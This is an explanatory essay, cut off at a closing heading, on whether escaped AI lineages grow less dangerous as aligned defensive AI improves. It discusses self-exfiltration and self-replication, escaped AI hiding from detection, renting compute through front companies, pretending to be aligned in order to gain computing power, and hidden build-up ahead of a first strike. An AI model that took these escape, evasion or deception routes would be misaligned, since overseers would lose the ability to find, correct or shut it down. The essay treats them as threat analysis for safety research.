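# Do later AI escapes become less dangerous as defensive AI improves?

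## What an AI escape is and what the catastrophic threshold measures

An AI escape happens when an AI system comes to run on computers where no authorized person controls it or can shut it off. Researchers worry about this because an escaped system could copy itself, gather money and computing power, and eventually do irreversible harm. How much harm it can do depends partly on what opposes it. Its prospects are good if it is the only capable AI around, but much worse if thousands of equally capable AI systems are searching for it, repairing the software it would break into, and watching the cloud accounts it would rent. Such systems are aligned defenders, meaning AI systems that do what their legitimate operators intend and that the operators use to find, block or outcompete escaped ones.

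AI keeps improving, and if the systems that stay under control improve with it, an escape in 2030 will meet a much stronger response than one in 2026, so later escapes may be less dangerous. The opposing argument is that an escaped system can improve too, and might do so faster than the systems trying to stop it. The two sides often talk past each other because they confuse the claim that defenses are getting stronger with the claim that escapes are getting less dangerous.

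### What gets out

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers called weights, which the research organization RAND describes as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Developers set the weights through training, a long and expensive process of adjusting the numbers until the model's outputs improve. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can then run the model, and copying the file is cheap. The weights of one mid-sized Chinese model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, take up about 119 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive.

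A model alone only turns an input into an output. To act in the world, it needs scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools, and feeds back the result of each step so the model can choose the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for an AI system that pursues goals in this way with little or no human oversight. A working copy of an agent therefore needs more than the model's weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as one that has the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the software needed to run the other two on a given machine.

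The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in an essay excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*, suggests a rule of thumb for whether a developer controls a model: "is the model running on your servers". If it is running on someone else's, the developer has to contact the owner of the machine, who may be slow or unwilling to help. Leike also thinks an escape to outside servers is probably impossible to reverse, because it is easy to make copies and backups and hard to find them all.

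The definition covers any route out. An agent might copy its own weights to an outside machine, a thief might take them, or someone might set a freely downloadable model running and then lose track of it. AI agents had already entered outside computer systems without authorization by 2026, but an agent that does this while its weights stay on the developer's servers has not escaped, because the developer can still switch it off. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a post about one such incident at OpenAI, argues that after every breakout the developer should have to show that no copy is running somewhere else. That seems reasonable, though it may be hard to do. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), even when only a limited group has received a model's weights, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody copied them further.

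### Why the descendants form a lineage

A single escaped copy is fairly fragile, because someone can unplug the machine it runs on. Escaped copies are harder to stop when they can make more copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed this kind of replication in a test setting. An agent broke into a server, installed a full working copy of itself and started it, and that copy then did the same to the next server without human help. The servers were built to be easy to break into, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether copies would survive on the open internet. But each copy had its own weights and depended on none of the others, so no single shutdown would have stopped them all.

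The descendants need not stay identical, either. A copy could retrain itself on new data, rewrite its scaffolding, or install a different model on the next machine. Air and colleagues point out that an escaped system too large for the hardware within reach might substitute a smaller model or train one to imitate it. These differences lead to selection. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), variants that evade detection better or earn money more efficiently will tend to replace those that don't, without any human or AI planning it. It therefore makes sense to treat an escaped system, its copies and its modified descendants as a single lineage, whose abilities and resources change over time and which can continue after the original copy is deleted.

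### The catastrophic threshold

An AI lineage can be impossible to stamp out and still be mostly a nuisance. *The Closing Window* allows that some systems able to replicate and adapt on their own might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. The ability to cause a catastrophe therefore needs to be measured separately from the ability to survive.

The catastrophic threshold is the minimum capability and resources a lineage would need to have a serious chance of causing irreversible global harm, given the defenses that exist at the time. Capability covers skills such as hacking, planning, persuasion and laboratory science. Resources covers computing power, money, machines and human helpers. People tend to forget that the threshold depends on the defenses.

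AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes as predefined model capabilities at which extra safety measures become necessary. These thresholds depend only on the model, which makes them convenient to test for. But as the same paper notes, risk also depends on factors outside the model, including how well prepared society is. The catastrophic threshold, by contrast, accounts for both the model and these outside factors, so it can change even if the model doesn't.

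Suppose an AI system escapes in 2026 and one copy sits on a forgotten disk until an automated job starts it in 2028. In the meantime, defenders have fixed many of the software flaws it could have used, cloud companies have become better at spotting customers who aren't people, and governments have perhaps stockpiled vaccines. The copy's weights are unchanged, so it is as capable as it was in 2026, but causing a catastrophe is now harder.

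This has already happened on a small scale with the Firefox web browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team searched its code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. The team then used an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more in version 150. Version 150 would be a harder target than version 147 for an escaped copy of Opus 4.6 trying to get into people's computers. Firefox is one program and would not decide whether an escape became catastrophic, but it shows how defensive AI can make a given escaped model less dangerous.

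Better defensive AI does not raise the threshold by itself, because the defense has to reach the machines. An attacker can still exploit a flaw that defenders know about but nobody has fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, 2026 the company had told the maintainers of open-source software about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had patches. Part of the gap arose because many of the reports were recent, and the count probably missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

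The threshold depends on more than software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts the ways of reducing harm from a given AI capability into avoidance, defense and remedy. Applied to an escaped lineage, avoidance might mean that cloud companies check who is renting their chips, to keep the lineage from getting the means to attack. Defense would stop or weaken an attack under way, and remedy would limit the damage afterwards, through measures such as backups or emergency food supplies. All three raise the threshold, but other changes can lower it. For example, if hospitals and power grids come to depend on networked software that nobody maintains, a weaker lineage could do more damage than before.

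Nobody has measured the catastrophic threshold, and probably nobody could. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about what combination of capabilities would let AI systems permanently escape human control, and that capabilities may interact in ways researchers don't yet understand. A single number also oversimplifies the threshold, because a brilliant lineage on one rented server is dangerous in a different way from a mediocre one on a million machines. There are presumably several routes to a global catastrophe, each with its own requirements, and the threshold is whatever the easiest route requires. Defenders therefore don't raise it by closing off one route if an easier one stays open.

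### The margin, and why the age of an escape matters

The useful quantity is the distance left to cover. The margin is the ratio between the catastrophic threshold and what an escaped lineage actually has:

margin = catastrophic threshold ÷ what the lineage has

If the threshold is 100 units and a lineage has 10, the margin is 10, and the lineage must become ten times stronger before it has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. At a margin of 1, it already has that chance. The units are fictional, but the ratio is useful because the dispute is about growth. The ratio falls when the lineage grows faster than the threshold and rises when the threshold grows faster.

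The following example, which uses invented numbers, separates the two claims. Suppose better defenses raise the threshold from 100 to 400 between 2026 and 2028. Whether an escape is then a quarter as worrying depends on which escape we mean.

| Case | Threshold | What the lineage has | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that escaped in 2026, as of 2026 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| The same lineage in 2028, no stronger | 400 | 10 | 40 |
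| The same lineage in 2028, twice as strong | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| The same lineage in 2028, eight times as strong | 400 | 80 | 5 |
| A new escape in 2028, from a model four times as strong | 400 | 40 | 10 |

The bottom row is a fresh escape, an escape by a copy of a current top model. It gets the benefit of all the progress its developer made before it left. If models and defenses improve at the same rate, every year's fresh escape starts with the same margin as the last, however high the threshold has climbed. The Firefox episode illustrates this as well, from the other side. The jump from 22 flaws to 271 made the browser safer, and it also suggests how much more a runaway copy of the stronger model could find in software that no defender had searched yet. (The comparison is rough, since nothing shows that Mozilla put the same effort into both searches.)

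A newly escaped AI has skills near the frontier but almost no resources, because it leaves the developer's data centers behind. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and much more hardware than the small models they tested.

An old lineage, one that escaped some time ago, may have had years to collect machines and money, but nobody is upgrading it. In the example, it has to become four times stronger just to keep the margin it started with. It can do that only by copying from others or by improving itself.

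Copying is the easier way for a lineage to improve. It could download newer models that developers have released to the public, or use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues describe distillation as cheap, with some researchers getting highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. They also note that it cannot directly push past the best existing models, because it needs a teacher. A lineage that relies on copying can therefore follow closely behind the best models but will not overtake them. The harder case is an old lineage that steals the weights of a current top model, because it would have the skill of a new escape as well as whatever it had already accumulated.

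### Self-improvement

The other way is self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes them or their successors more capable. At an AI company, people think of a change to how a model learns, write the code, run an experiment and keep what works. An AI system that can do those jobs can work on its own successor, and if the successor is better at them, the next round may go faster. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), AI agents might make rapid gains this way, though this is highly uncertain. One danger is what the paper calls adaptation lag, in which safety and governance measures fall behind quickly changing capabilities. In terms of the margin, the lineage becomes more capable, but the threshold doesn't rise until people catch up.

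A system in hiding would find it hard to run the first and largest stage of training unnoticed, since Bengio and colleagues write that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Further training of an existing model takes much less time and hardware, and better scaffolding may need no training at all, so an old lineage would presumably begin with those. The defenders can do the same research with far more hardware and without having to hide, so AI's ability to improve itself could benefit either side.

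There are three main views on whether the margin widens, holds or shrinks over time. On the stronger-defenders view, it widens, at least for old lineages, because aligned AI has more computing power and raises the threshold faster than an escaped lineage can grow. On the catch-up view, it can shrink, because a small lineage that improves at a faster rate will eventually overtake a large opponent, however far behind it starts. On the hardening view, the race between AI systems matters less, and the surest way to widen the margin is to make software, buildings and public health harder to damage, whoever the attacker is and however recently it escaped.

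## The case that later escapes are less dangerous

The stronger-defenders view begins with a head count. On the day an AI system escapes, nearly all the other capable AI systems in the world are still working for somebody, and they will go on improving while the escaped one looks for a place to run. The argument has four premises:

1. Aligned systems hold most of the world's computing power, money and other resources.
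2. They keep improving, at least as fast as an escaped lineage does.
3. Their operators can turn that strength into defense.
4. Having to hide slows an escaped lineage down.

The first premise sets the size of the defenders' lead, and the second keeps the lineage from closing it. The third is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because resources widen the margin only if they raise the catastrophic threshold. If an economy used its advanced AI only to write advertisements, a lineage would find it no harder to attack than before. The fourth premise turns a steady lead into a growing one, because the effort a lineage puts into staying hidden can't go toward growth.

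The premises apply better to a lineage that escaped long ago than to an AI that has just escaped, because the second premise also applies to the newer AI until the day it leaves. New escapes could still become less dangerous, because they start with so few resources. If one copy starts on a single rented server in 2026 and another does the same in 2030, the second will probably face far more machines working for defenders, though its own server will also be faster.

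### Why a majority might keep its share

Whoever holds most of the resources today may not hold most of them later. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to say when they would. The post concerns the very long run, in which people and AI systems compete for influence over the whole future, but the reasoning also applies to an escaped lineage and its pursuers.

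Suppose unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. We can divide the humans into 99 groups that each control 1 percent, the same share as the AI. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI is, each group and the AI should expect to end up with equal shares, so humans together should expect to keep 99 percent.

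The step that needs defending is "as good at gaining influence as the AI is". Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, humans with the same share of resources could follow a comparable plan and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. For example, if an unaligned AI can make money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades for its owner. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that the opponent could have used.

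Christiano took the symmetry argument from a mathematical result by Jessica Taylor. In Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, each of *n* players chooses an action, and the rules divide a prize among them in nonnegative shares that add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so swapping two players' actions swaps their shares. An unknown fact about the world can also affect the shares, and nobody needs good guesses about it.

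Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation, provided it knows how the other players choose their actions. For example, with *k* = 100, a coalition of 99 percent of the players can secure at least 99 percent of the prize in expectation. To prove this, Taylor splits the coalition into 99 teams, each as large as the opposing side, and has every team choose its actions independently using the opponents' method. By symmetry, each team expects the same share as the opponents. Since there are 100 equal sides, the opponents can expect no more than a hundredth of the prize.

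This result is weaker than it may sound. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that it guarantees a majority no more than its proportional share, and Taylor agreed. The commenter then found that in some games, a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize, which is less than its proportional share. The theorem also covers only expected shares, which matters for escapes. It holds both for a lineage that reliably ends up with 1 percent of everything, which is tolerable, and for one that has a 1 percent chance of ending up with all of it, which is not.

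### What would make the share shrink

Under strategy-stealing, a lineage's share should therefore stay the same. That eases the fear that a small share will inevitably become a large one, but it doesn't make later escapes less dangerous, because a lineage that keeps 1 percent of a growing world is growing too.

The lineage's share of resources falls only if something slows its growth or shrinks it directly. The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect of each over five years, assuming the aligned side doubles its resources every year.

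| Case | Aligned side | Lineage | Lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Lineage also doubles every year | 3,168 | 32 | 1% |
| Hiding cuts its growth to 50% a year | 3,168 | 7.6 | 0.24% |
| Defenders also shut down a third of it every year | 3,168 | 1 | 0.03% |

The second row shows strategy-stealing alone. The third adds the disadvantage of having to hide, and the fourth adds pursuit. Christiano expects something like pursuit in practice. He writes that a majority "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad" instead of copying it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment summarizing Christiano's post, wrote that humans could do better than keeping their 99 percent by coordinating to shut down any unaligned systems.

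Taylor's post also contains a game in which the majority takes nearly everything. Every player picks one of many possible actions, and the prize goes only to those who picked the most popular one. A majority can choose an action at random, tell its own members, and leave everyone else to guess. A real-world counterpart might be a set of credentials that cloud companies agree to demand and that a lineage can't forge. But Taylor built the game to show that such a rout is possible, and it depends on the majority keeping a secret. As Taylor points out, it seems easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. (The proportional result doesn't have this weakness, because each team only has to coordinate as well as the opponents do.)

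The safety margin can narrow even when the lineage's share shrinks. In the table's third row, the lineage's share falls by three quarters while its resources grow more than sevenfold. If the easiest route to catastrophe is to make a pathogen for which nobody has a vaccine, the lineage may need a fixed amount of laboratory skill and equipment, however rich its opponents are. It would then be closer to the threshold after five years than at the start. The defenders' wealth helps only if they have spent some of it on vaccines or on keeping the lineage away from laboratories.

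### Who holds the resources

The first premise assumes that the systems counted as aligned really are aligned. Shah was puzzled about how the world would reach the 99 percent starting point, since the usual worry is that people fail to solve alignment, deploy unaligned AI anyway, and so hand most resources to it. Shah could see it happening if people mostly solve alignment while AI advances gradually, but somebody still creates an unaligned system by accident or on purpose. The argument needs roughly that situation. It covers an occasional escape from a generally well-behaved population of AI systems, but doesn't apply if the whole population is bad.

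Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, makes a similar distinction. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) says he thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned. He considers it "maybe OK" if less powerful ones are misaligned, but very much not OK if the most powerful ones are. He was explaining, in an exchange with Vitalik Buterin about defensive technology, why making the world harder to attack might not be enough.

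An old lineage that has fallen behind fits the tolerable case well. A newly escaped AI is harder to classify, because it may be as skilled as any AI in the world but have few resources. If "powerful" means skilled, it is one of the systems that have to be aligned, but if the word includes resources, it starts out among the least powerful. The stronger-defenders view holds only if "powerful" includes resources and defenders act before the lineage can use its skill to gain them.

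In the same discussion, Kokotajlo also feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, perhaps because the stronger system would think of a strategy that they hadn't. Another researcher, Tom Davidson, thought a six-month lag would be fine because physical infrastructure takes many years to build. They were discussing a misaligned system that leads the world and has a company behind it, which is a worse case than a lineage on rented servers. But their disagreement shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether a lead in intelligence gives a system an advantage before anyone uses it to build factories.

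### A world already changed by weaker AI

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues that by the time an AI can invent nanotechnology (machinery built molecule by molecule) and use it to defeat humanity, slightly weaker systems will already have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed human research. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone and often describes it using nanotechnology to do so. Christiano thinks many stories of AI takeover get the order of events wrong, because in them a single system appears in a world much like today's and overpowers it.

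The continuity premise is that a system able to take over comes after slightly weaker systems that people have already put to profitable use. One reason to believe it is that developers train their models to do impressive things, and training works against any model that holds back. So a model that could invent nanotechnology should follow models that did something a little less impressive. Self-improvement would be gradual too, because it would mostly be ordinary research and development, which AI gets better at little by little. Christiano thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research.

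This leaves an escaped lineage with fewer easy opportunities. Christiano writes of aligned AI consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. By free energy he means unclaimed opportunities, which might include unpatched flaws, idle computers, and profitable jobs that no AI does yet. The first AI able to find software flaws by the thousand would have many to exploit if nobody else had looked. If a slightly weaker AI had already spent a year finding flaws in the same software so that they could be fixed, only the ones it missed would remain. The Firefox repairs are a small example of this.

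The stronger model still found plenty of flaws in Firefox. Continuity means that earlier systems have changed the world, but not necessarily in a way that helps defense. Yudkowsky makes this point in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. If gradual progress keeps defensive AI ahead of destructive AI, he asks, where is the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why didn't someone build it beforehand? One missing product doesn't prove a general rule, but it is a reason for caution. Companies have little reason to build protection against a harm that hasn't happened yet, because people rarely pay for it.

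Christiano's list of agreements with Yudkowsky also limits how reassuring continuity is. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable within years, perhaps months. He also sees very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. The continuity argument therefore applies mainly to systems near the threshold, and gives little reason to expect that humanity would survive an escape by a system far above it.

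The length of the intermediate stage matters a great deal because patches, vaccines and cloud inspections take time to put in place. As a rough measure, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. In 2022, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. By 2026 he had apparently become less confident that takeoff would be slow. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave a slow takeoff only a 40 percent chance.

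That figure is secondhand, and a fast takeoff can still be continuous. Slightly weaker systems would exist, but for weeks instead of years. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* combines the two ideas. It predicts no single moment when AI becomes general, and no clear gap between AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and powerful agents working at large scale. If so, weaker AI would have come first, but defenders might have had little time to use it.

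### Turning strength into defense

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* looks at whether aligned AI could hold off AI capable of a takeover. Possible defenses include better detection of cyberattacks and disease outbreaks, faster vaccine design, and protection for power grids and data centers. The paper also suggests having aligned AI fill important economic niches, so that hostile systems find fewer resources and footholds, which is the same idea as Christiano's free energy. If aligned AI already does the world's freelance programming cheaply and well, a lineage can't easily pay for its servers by doing that work.

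However, aligned AI can fill only the legal niches. Theft can be very profitable, and law-abiding systems won't compete there. A lineage may also need only a small economic footprint to do terrible damage, in which case it can survive in the niches that aligned AI leaves unfilled.

The law also limits pursuit. A court can hold a defensive AI's operators liable, so the AI has to stay within the law, while a lineage breaks into any server it can. The post compares several legal forms for a defender. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but may have few options on anyone else's. An AI police force has wider powers, but only inside its own territory and after a crime. An army can operate abroad but risks starting a war. A lineage that spreads its copies over thirty countries could exploit these limits.

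But obeying the law also helps defenders, because they can get money, staff, communication channels, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities without stealing or faking them. For example, a cloud company will open its records to police who have a warrant. The post doesn't firmly conclude which side has the overall advantage.

It does state one principle, the "single domain theorem", that makes the third premise harder to satisfy. If offense can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defense fails. The easiest route likewise sets the catastrophic threshold. The defenders' average strength is therefore a poor guide to the margin, and an argument that counts their total resources will tend to be too optimistic.

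### The cost of hiding

Alexey Turchin, in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, gives the main reason for thinking that an escaped lineage would grow more slowly than its opponents, which is that its three tasks interfere with each other. It has to hide from humans and other AIs, improve itself to have any advantage over those AIs, and gather the money, computing power and allies it needs to take over.

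Large training runs improve a lineage but make it easier to notice. Gathering resources also draws attention, and it takes effort away from improvement. A lineage could alternate between hiding and growing, but this takes longer than growing continuously. Turchin thinks the delay would be harmless in a static world, but the lineage has to keep up with many AI projects that are advancing quickly in the open. Turchin compares the lineage to a startup that also has to conceal its owners and its final goals.

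A commenter on Turchin's post replied that it isn't difficult to do large training runs in secret. Outsiders know no details about the training runs of the AI companies SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin conceded the point but answered that data center providers presumably know who their customers are.

I̶n̶ the end these are two kinds of secrecy.

A company can keep its methods from the public even though its landlord, bank and tax office know it exists. A lineage that rents machines also has to deceive their owner for as long as it rents them. That seems considerably harder, though a front company with a human director might manage it. A data center's operator may also know a customer's name without knowing what the customer's chips are computing.

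Turchin's point applies most strongly to a lineage that is trying to lead the world in AI research. A lineage that relies on copying newer public models has much less to conceal, so hiding needn't make it fall far behind.

Turchin concludes that the AI with the real advantage is one that pretends to be aligned and makes a pact with the owner of a large AI company, since it gets unlimited computing power and doesn't need to hide. If that is right, escapes may matter less over time partly because a misaligned AI has better options than escaping.

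### Objections to strategy-stealing

Hiding also puts the defenders at a disadvantage, because it is hard to copy an opponent you can't see. In comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised the possibility of cryptic strategies, which an unaligned AI devises and an aligned AI can't observe or can't understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI can find such a strategy by using whatever procedure its opponent used, so it doesn't have to watch and imitate the opponent. If both sides have equally good planners, for example, both should discover that a certain kind of business is profitable.

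This reply works fairly well for gathering resources, though it relies on equal planning ability, whereas Taylor's theorem requires the majority to know the opponents' policy. It also doesn't help a defender locate the lineage, because a defender who has worked out every good hiding place may still have to search them all.

The objection is more serious when one side can destroy the other. Suppose a lineage holding 1 percent of resources could release a plague that would kill nearly everyone. The defenders may be just as capable of destroying the lineage, but that protects them only if they know it exists, know where it is, and act first. This problem can't arise in Taylor's game, because the shares always add up to 1 and no move can shrink the prize.

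Christiano's list of eleven ways the assumption could fail includes several versions of this. Humans need food, air and ecosystems, so an AI that cares about none of them can threaten all three, although AI also depends on fragile infrastructure. A group with 1 percent of resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and those holding the other 99 percent could not make the same threat. Christiano had no strong view on how severe this bargaining problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal. Dai added that some people might build AI to kill everyone, and Christiano agreed that those who want a barren universe have an advantage.

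Christiano's remaining point is that a majority can stop a minority outright. This is a good answer only if the defenders find the lineage while it is still weak. When applied to escapes, the argument therefore depends heavily on detection, which strategy-stealing does not address.

A majority may also not use all of its resources to compete for influence over the future, because people want many other things. Christiano gives the example of an AI that spends all of its 1 percent on gaining influence while humans spend only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI is then competing with 1 percent against 9.9 percent, and can expect about a tenth of the influence instead of a hundredth. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and suggests that the majority might recover some of it through taxes. The same arithmetic is worse for defenders against an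 escape. If they devote only a thousandth of their resources to defense, a lineage with a thousandth of the world's resources can match them by using everything it has.

Dai's deepest doubt is about corrigible AIs, meaning those that accept correction from their users, including being shut down. He argued that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also carry out their mistakes, and will lose to one that pursues its goal with superhuman skill. He gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may know that your opponent is getting the better position, but you can't do anything about it unless you hand every move to an AI of your own that plays to win.

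Christiano answered that an obedient AI could pursue a general goal rather than follow detailed instructions. The user would ask it to make money and keep the proceeds under the user's control, rather than tell it to start a car company because car companies are profitable. More generally, the user would ask it to acquire influence that the user can direct later. If the user expected the resources that other agents were gathering to be more useful, the AI would gather those instead. Dai wasn't satisfied, and asked how an AI could do this without taking over the long-term planning that obedience was supposed to leave with people. The discussion ended without agreement.

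Christiano's argument seems stronger for hunting an escaped lineage. People can give the order "Find the copies and shut them down" without understanding each step, and they can check fairly easily whether a server has stopped. Dai's chess example applies more to fast fights, such as a break-in that is over in minutes, where an AI that waits for a human's approval would respond too late. That delay is part of the alignment tax, the speed or capability lost by keeping an AI safe.

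Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. Twenty-three readers of the post estimated the probability that it is good enough to act on. Their median was 28 percent, and Kokotajlo's estimate was 21 percent. This was a small, self-selected group judging a claim about influence over the entire long-run future. Containing an escaped lineage is less demanding, since defenders only have to keep it below the catastrophic threshold. But they have less room for error, because a lineage that crosses the threshold once may leave nobody to win back the lost share of influence.

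## The case that a small escaped lineage can catch up

Most people who hold the catch-up view accept that an escaped lineage would start far behind. They doubt that the gap would last, because having more computers and money may not help defenders much against an opponent that can make itself smarter. Some also doubt that the lineage needs to match the defenders' resources, since it might be carrying something valuable enough to sell or might find one kind of attack that nobody can stop.

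### Could one small project outgrow the world?

The idea goes back to an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, lists a live debate between them in 2011 and another post by Hanson in 2014. "Foom" means an AI going from unimpressive to overwhelming within days or weeks.

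Hanson predicted the effects of AI from the history of economic growth. Humans, farming and industry each sped up growth when they arrived, by factors that seemed to him roughly similar, and he expected the next big change to resemble them. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky objected to grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry. All three may speed up growth, he argued, but they work so differently that one is a poor guide to another.

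Yudkowsky looked instead at what produces improvements. He argued that for most of history, it has stayed nearly the same while its products got better. The evolution of cats didn't change how natural selection works, and scientists build on earlier science with much the same brains as the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be different, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a wheelbarrow. If it moves at a constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly, but if its speed is proportional to the distance it has already gone, that distance grows exponentially.

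Yudkowsky expected this only above a threshold of ability. He thought a weaker AI would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Some objected that each small improvement might take exponentially more work than the last. He answered that natural selection produced humans under roughly constant pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each step.

Hanson's post *AI Go Foom* summarizes the case as the claim that "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins", whatever its initial disadvantage. Yudkowsky preferred his own wording, but Hanson's summary is close to the argument people now make about escaped lineages.

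Hanson himself doubted that the ability to change oneself is worth so much. An AI that can rewrite all of its code may still not know how to improve it. In his reading of history, farming began when people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place, and industry began when the economy was large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. If AI progress also comes from many people and systems building on each other's work, a lineage in hiding is badly placed to lead it.

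He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's theory, as it then stood, didn't address how unequally the gains would be distributed. This is the more serious gap for escapes, because if self-improvement makes every AI grow explosively, the lineage's pursuers grow explosively too.

A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that computing power turned out to be much more important than Yudkowsky's models implied. This weakens the case for catching up, because an escaped AI leaves its computing power behind.

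*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes the objection that an AI's owners would notice its early growth. The AI would not yet be superintelligent, so superintelligence couldn't explain why they missed it. Its reply is that developers often don't know what a model can do during training or for some time afterward. An escaped lineage has no owner, so the objection applies only if pursuers are watching the lineage.

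### A version that needs very little hardware

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a modern version of the small-project case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), and he doesn't think it requires self-improvement. He expects some new kind of AI, closer to the human brain, to replace language models and to need "frighteningly little" computing power. His main evidence is the brain, which is specified by a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming, science and computers with that one design, though it didn't evolve for any of them.

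Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years. He says more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance probably disagree with him, because they expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence.

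If Byrnes is right, a lineage on a handful of machines could do the decisive research, but so could many others. He expects that tens of thousands of people and organizations could train such a system once the method was known. The AIs working for people would be more likely than the lineage to find the method first, because there are more of them.

Byrnes expects language models to be only a helpful tool in that search. He thinks the idea behind the new kind of AI might be simple and still take a long time to find, as putting wheels on suitcases did. If language models can do more of the searching than he expects, whoever runs the most of them will have the advantage, and that is unlikely to be a lineage in hiding.

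### Hide, build up and strike first

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, gives a different reason to worry, one that doesn't involve an escaped AI, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He supposes that alignment succeeds, in the sense that AIs follow their owners' orders, and that more and more people own AIs that can improve themselves. In this scenario, someone eventually orders their AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

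The AI could set up factories that build more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary. It would use them to make itself smarter and design new weapons, then attack when it had a weapon that would work. Better network security might not help much, because the AI could do most of this away from other people's networks.

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but the first to attack probably wins, so waiting is dangerous. He thinks the least scrupulous player is likely to move first, because decent people don't usually start by asking for a hidden robot army and they hesitate to risk mass destruction. An escaped lineage with hostile goals would not hesitate.

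A commenter found a contradiction in this. Herd had also argued that it would be difficult for the leading AI project to carry out a pivotal act, a drastic step to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. But if attacking first wins so easily, the leading project could do it, and that attack would be the pivotal act. If such an act is too hard, the attacker can't stop new rivals from appearing either, and hasn't really won.

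Herd agreed that both take the same capabilities, but he worried that the people who have them may be unwilling to use them. A pivotal act might be bloody and might start a nuclear war, so responsible leaders could put it off until somebody worse acted. After discussing the post with readers, though, he came to think that the first groups to control such AI probably would attempt a pivotal act before the AI spread, even at some risk.

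Unwillingness is a much weaker explanation when the rival is an escaped AI. A government that would never sabotage another country's laboratories may be willing to delete an escaped AI from a rented server. It could still hesitate if the server were abroad or if finding the AI required monitoring everyone's computers. But stopping one lineage doesn't require taking over the world, and defenders can begin without a war.

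For Herd's story to work, the hidden AI must also outgrow all the AIs working in the open, which could be improving themselves too. Their owners might hold them back out of caution, but would have less reason to once they knew about the escaped lineage.

The number of players also matters. Herd thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, somewhat as it has survived with nine nuclear-armed states, but he is much less hopeful about a large and growing number. Every lineage that survives in hiding adds a player that nobody can negotiate with in the usual way.

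### What kind of weapon would let the weaker side win?

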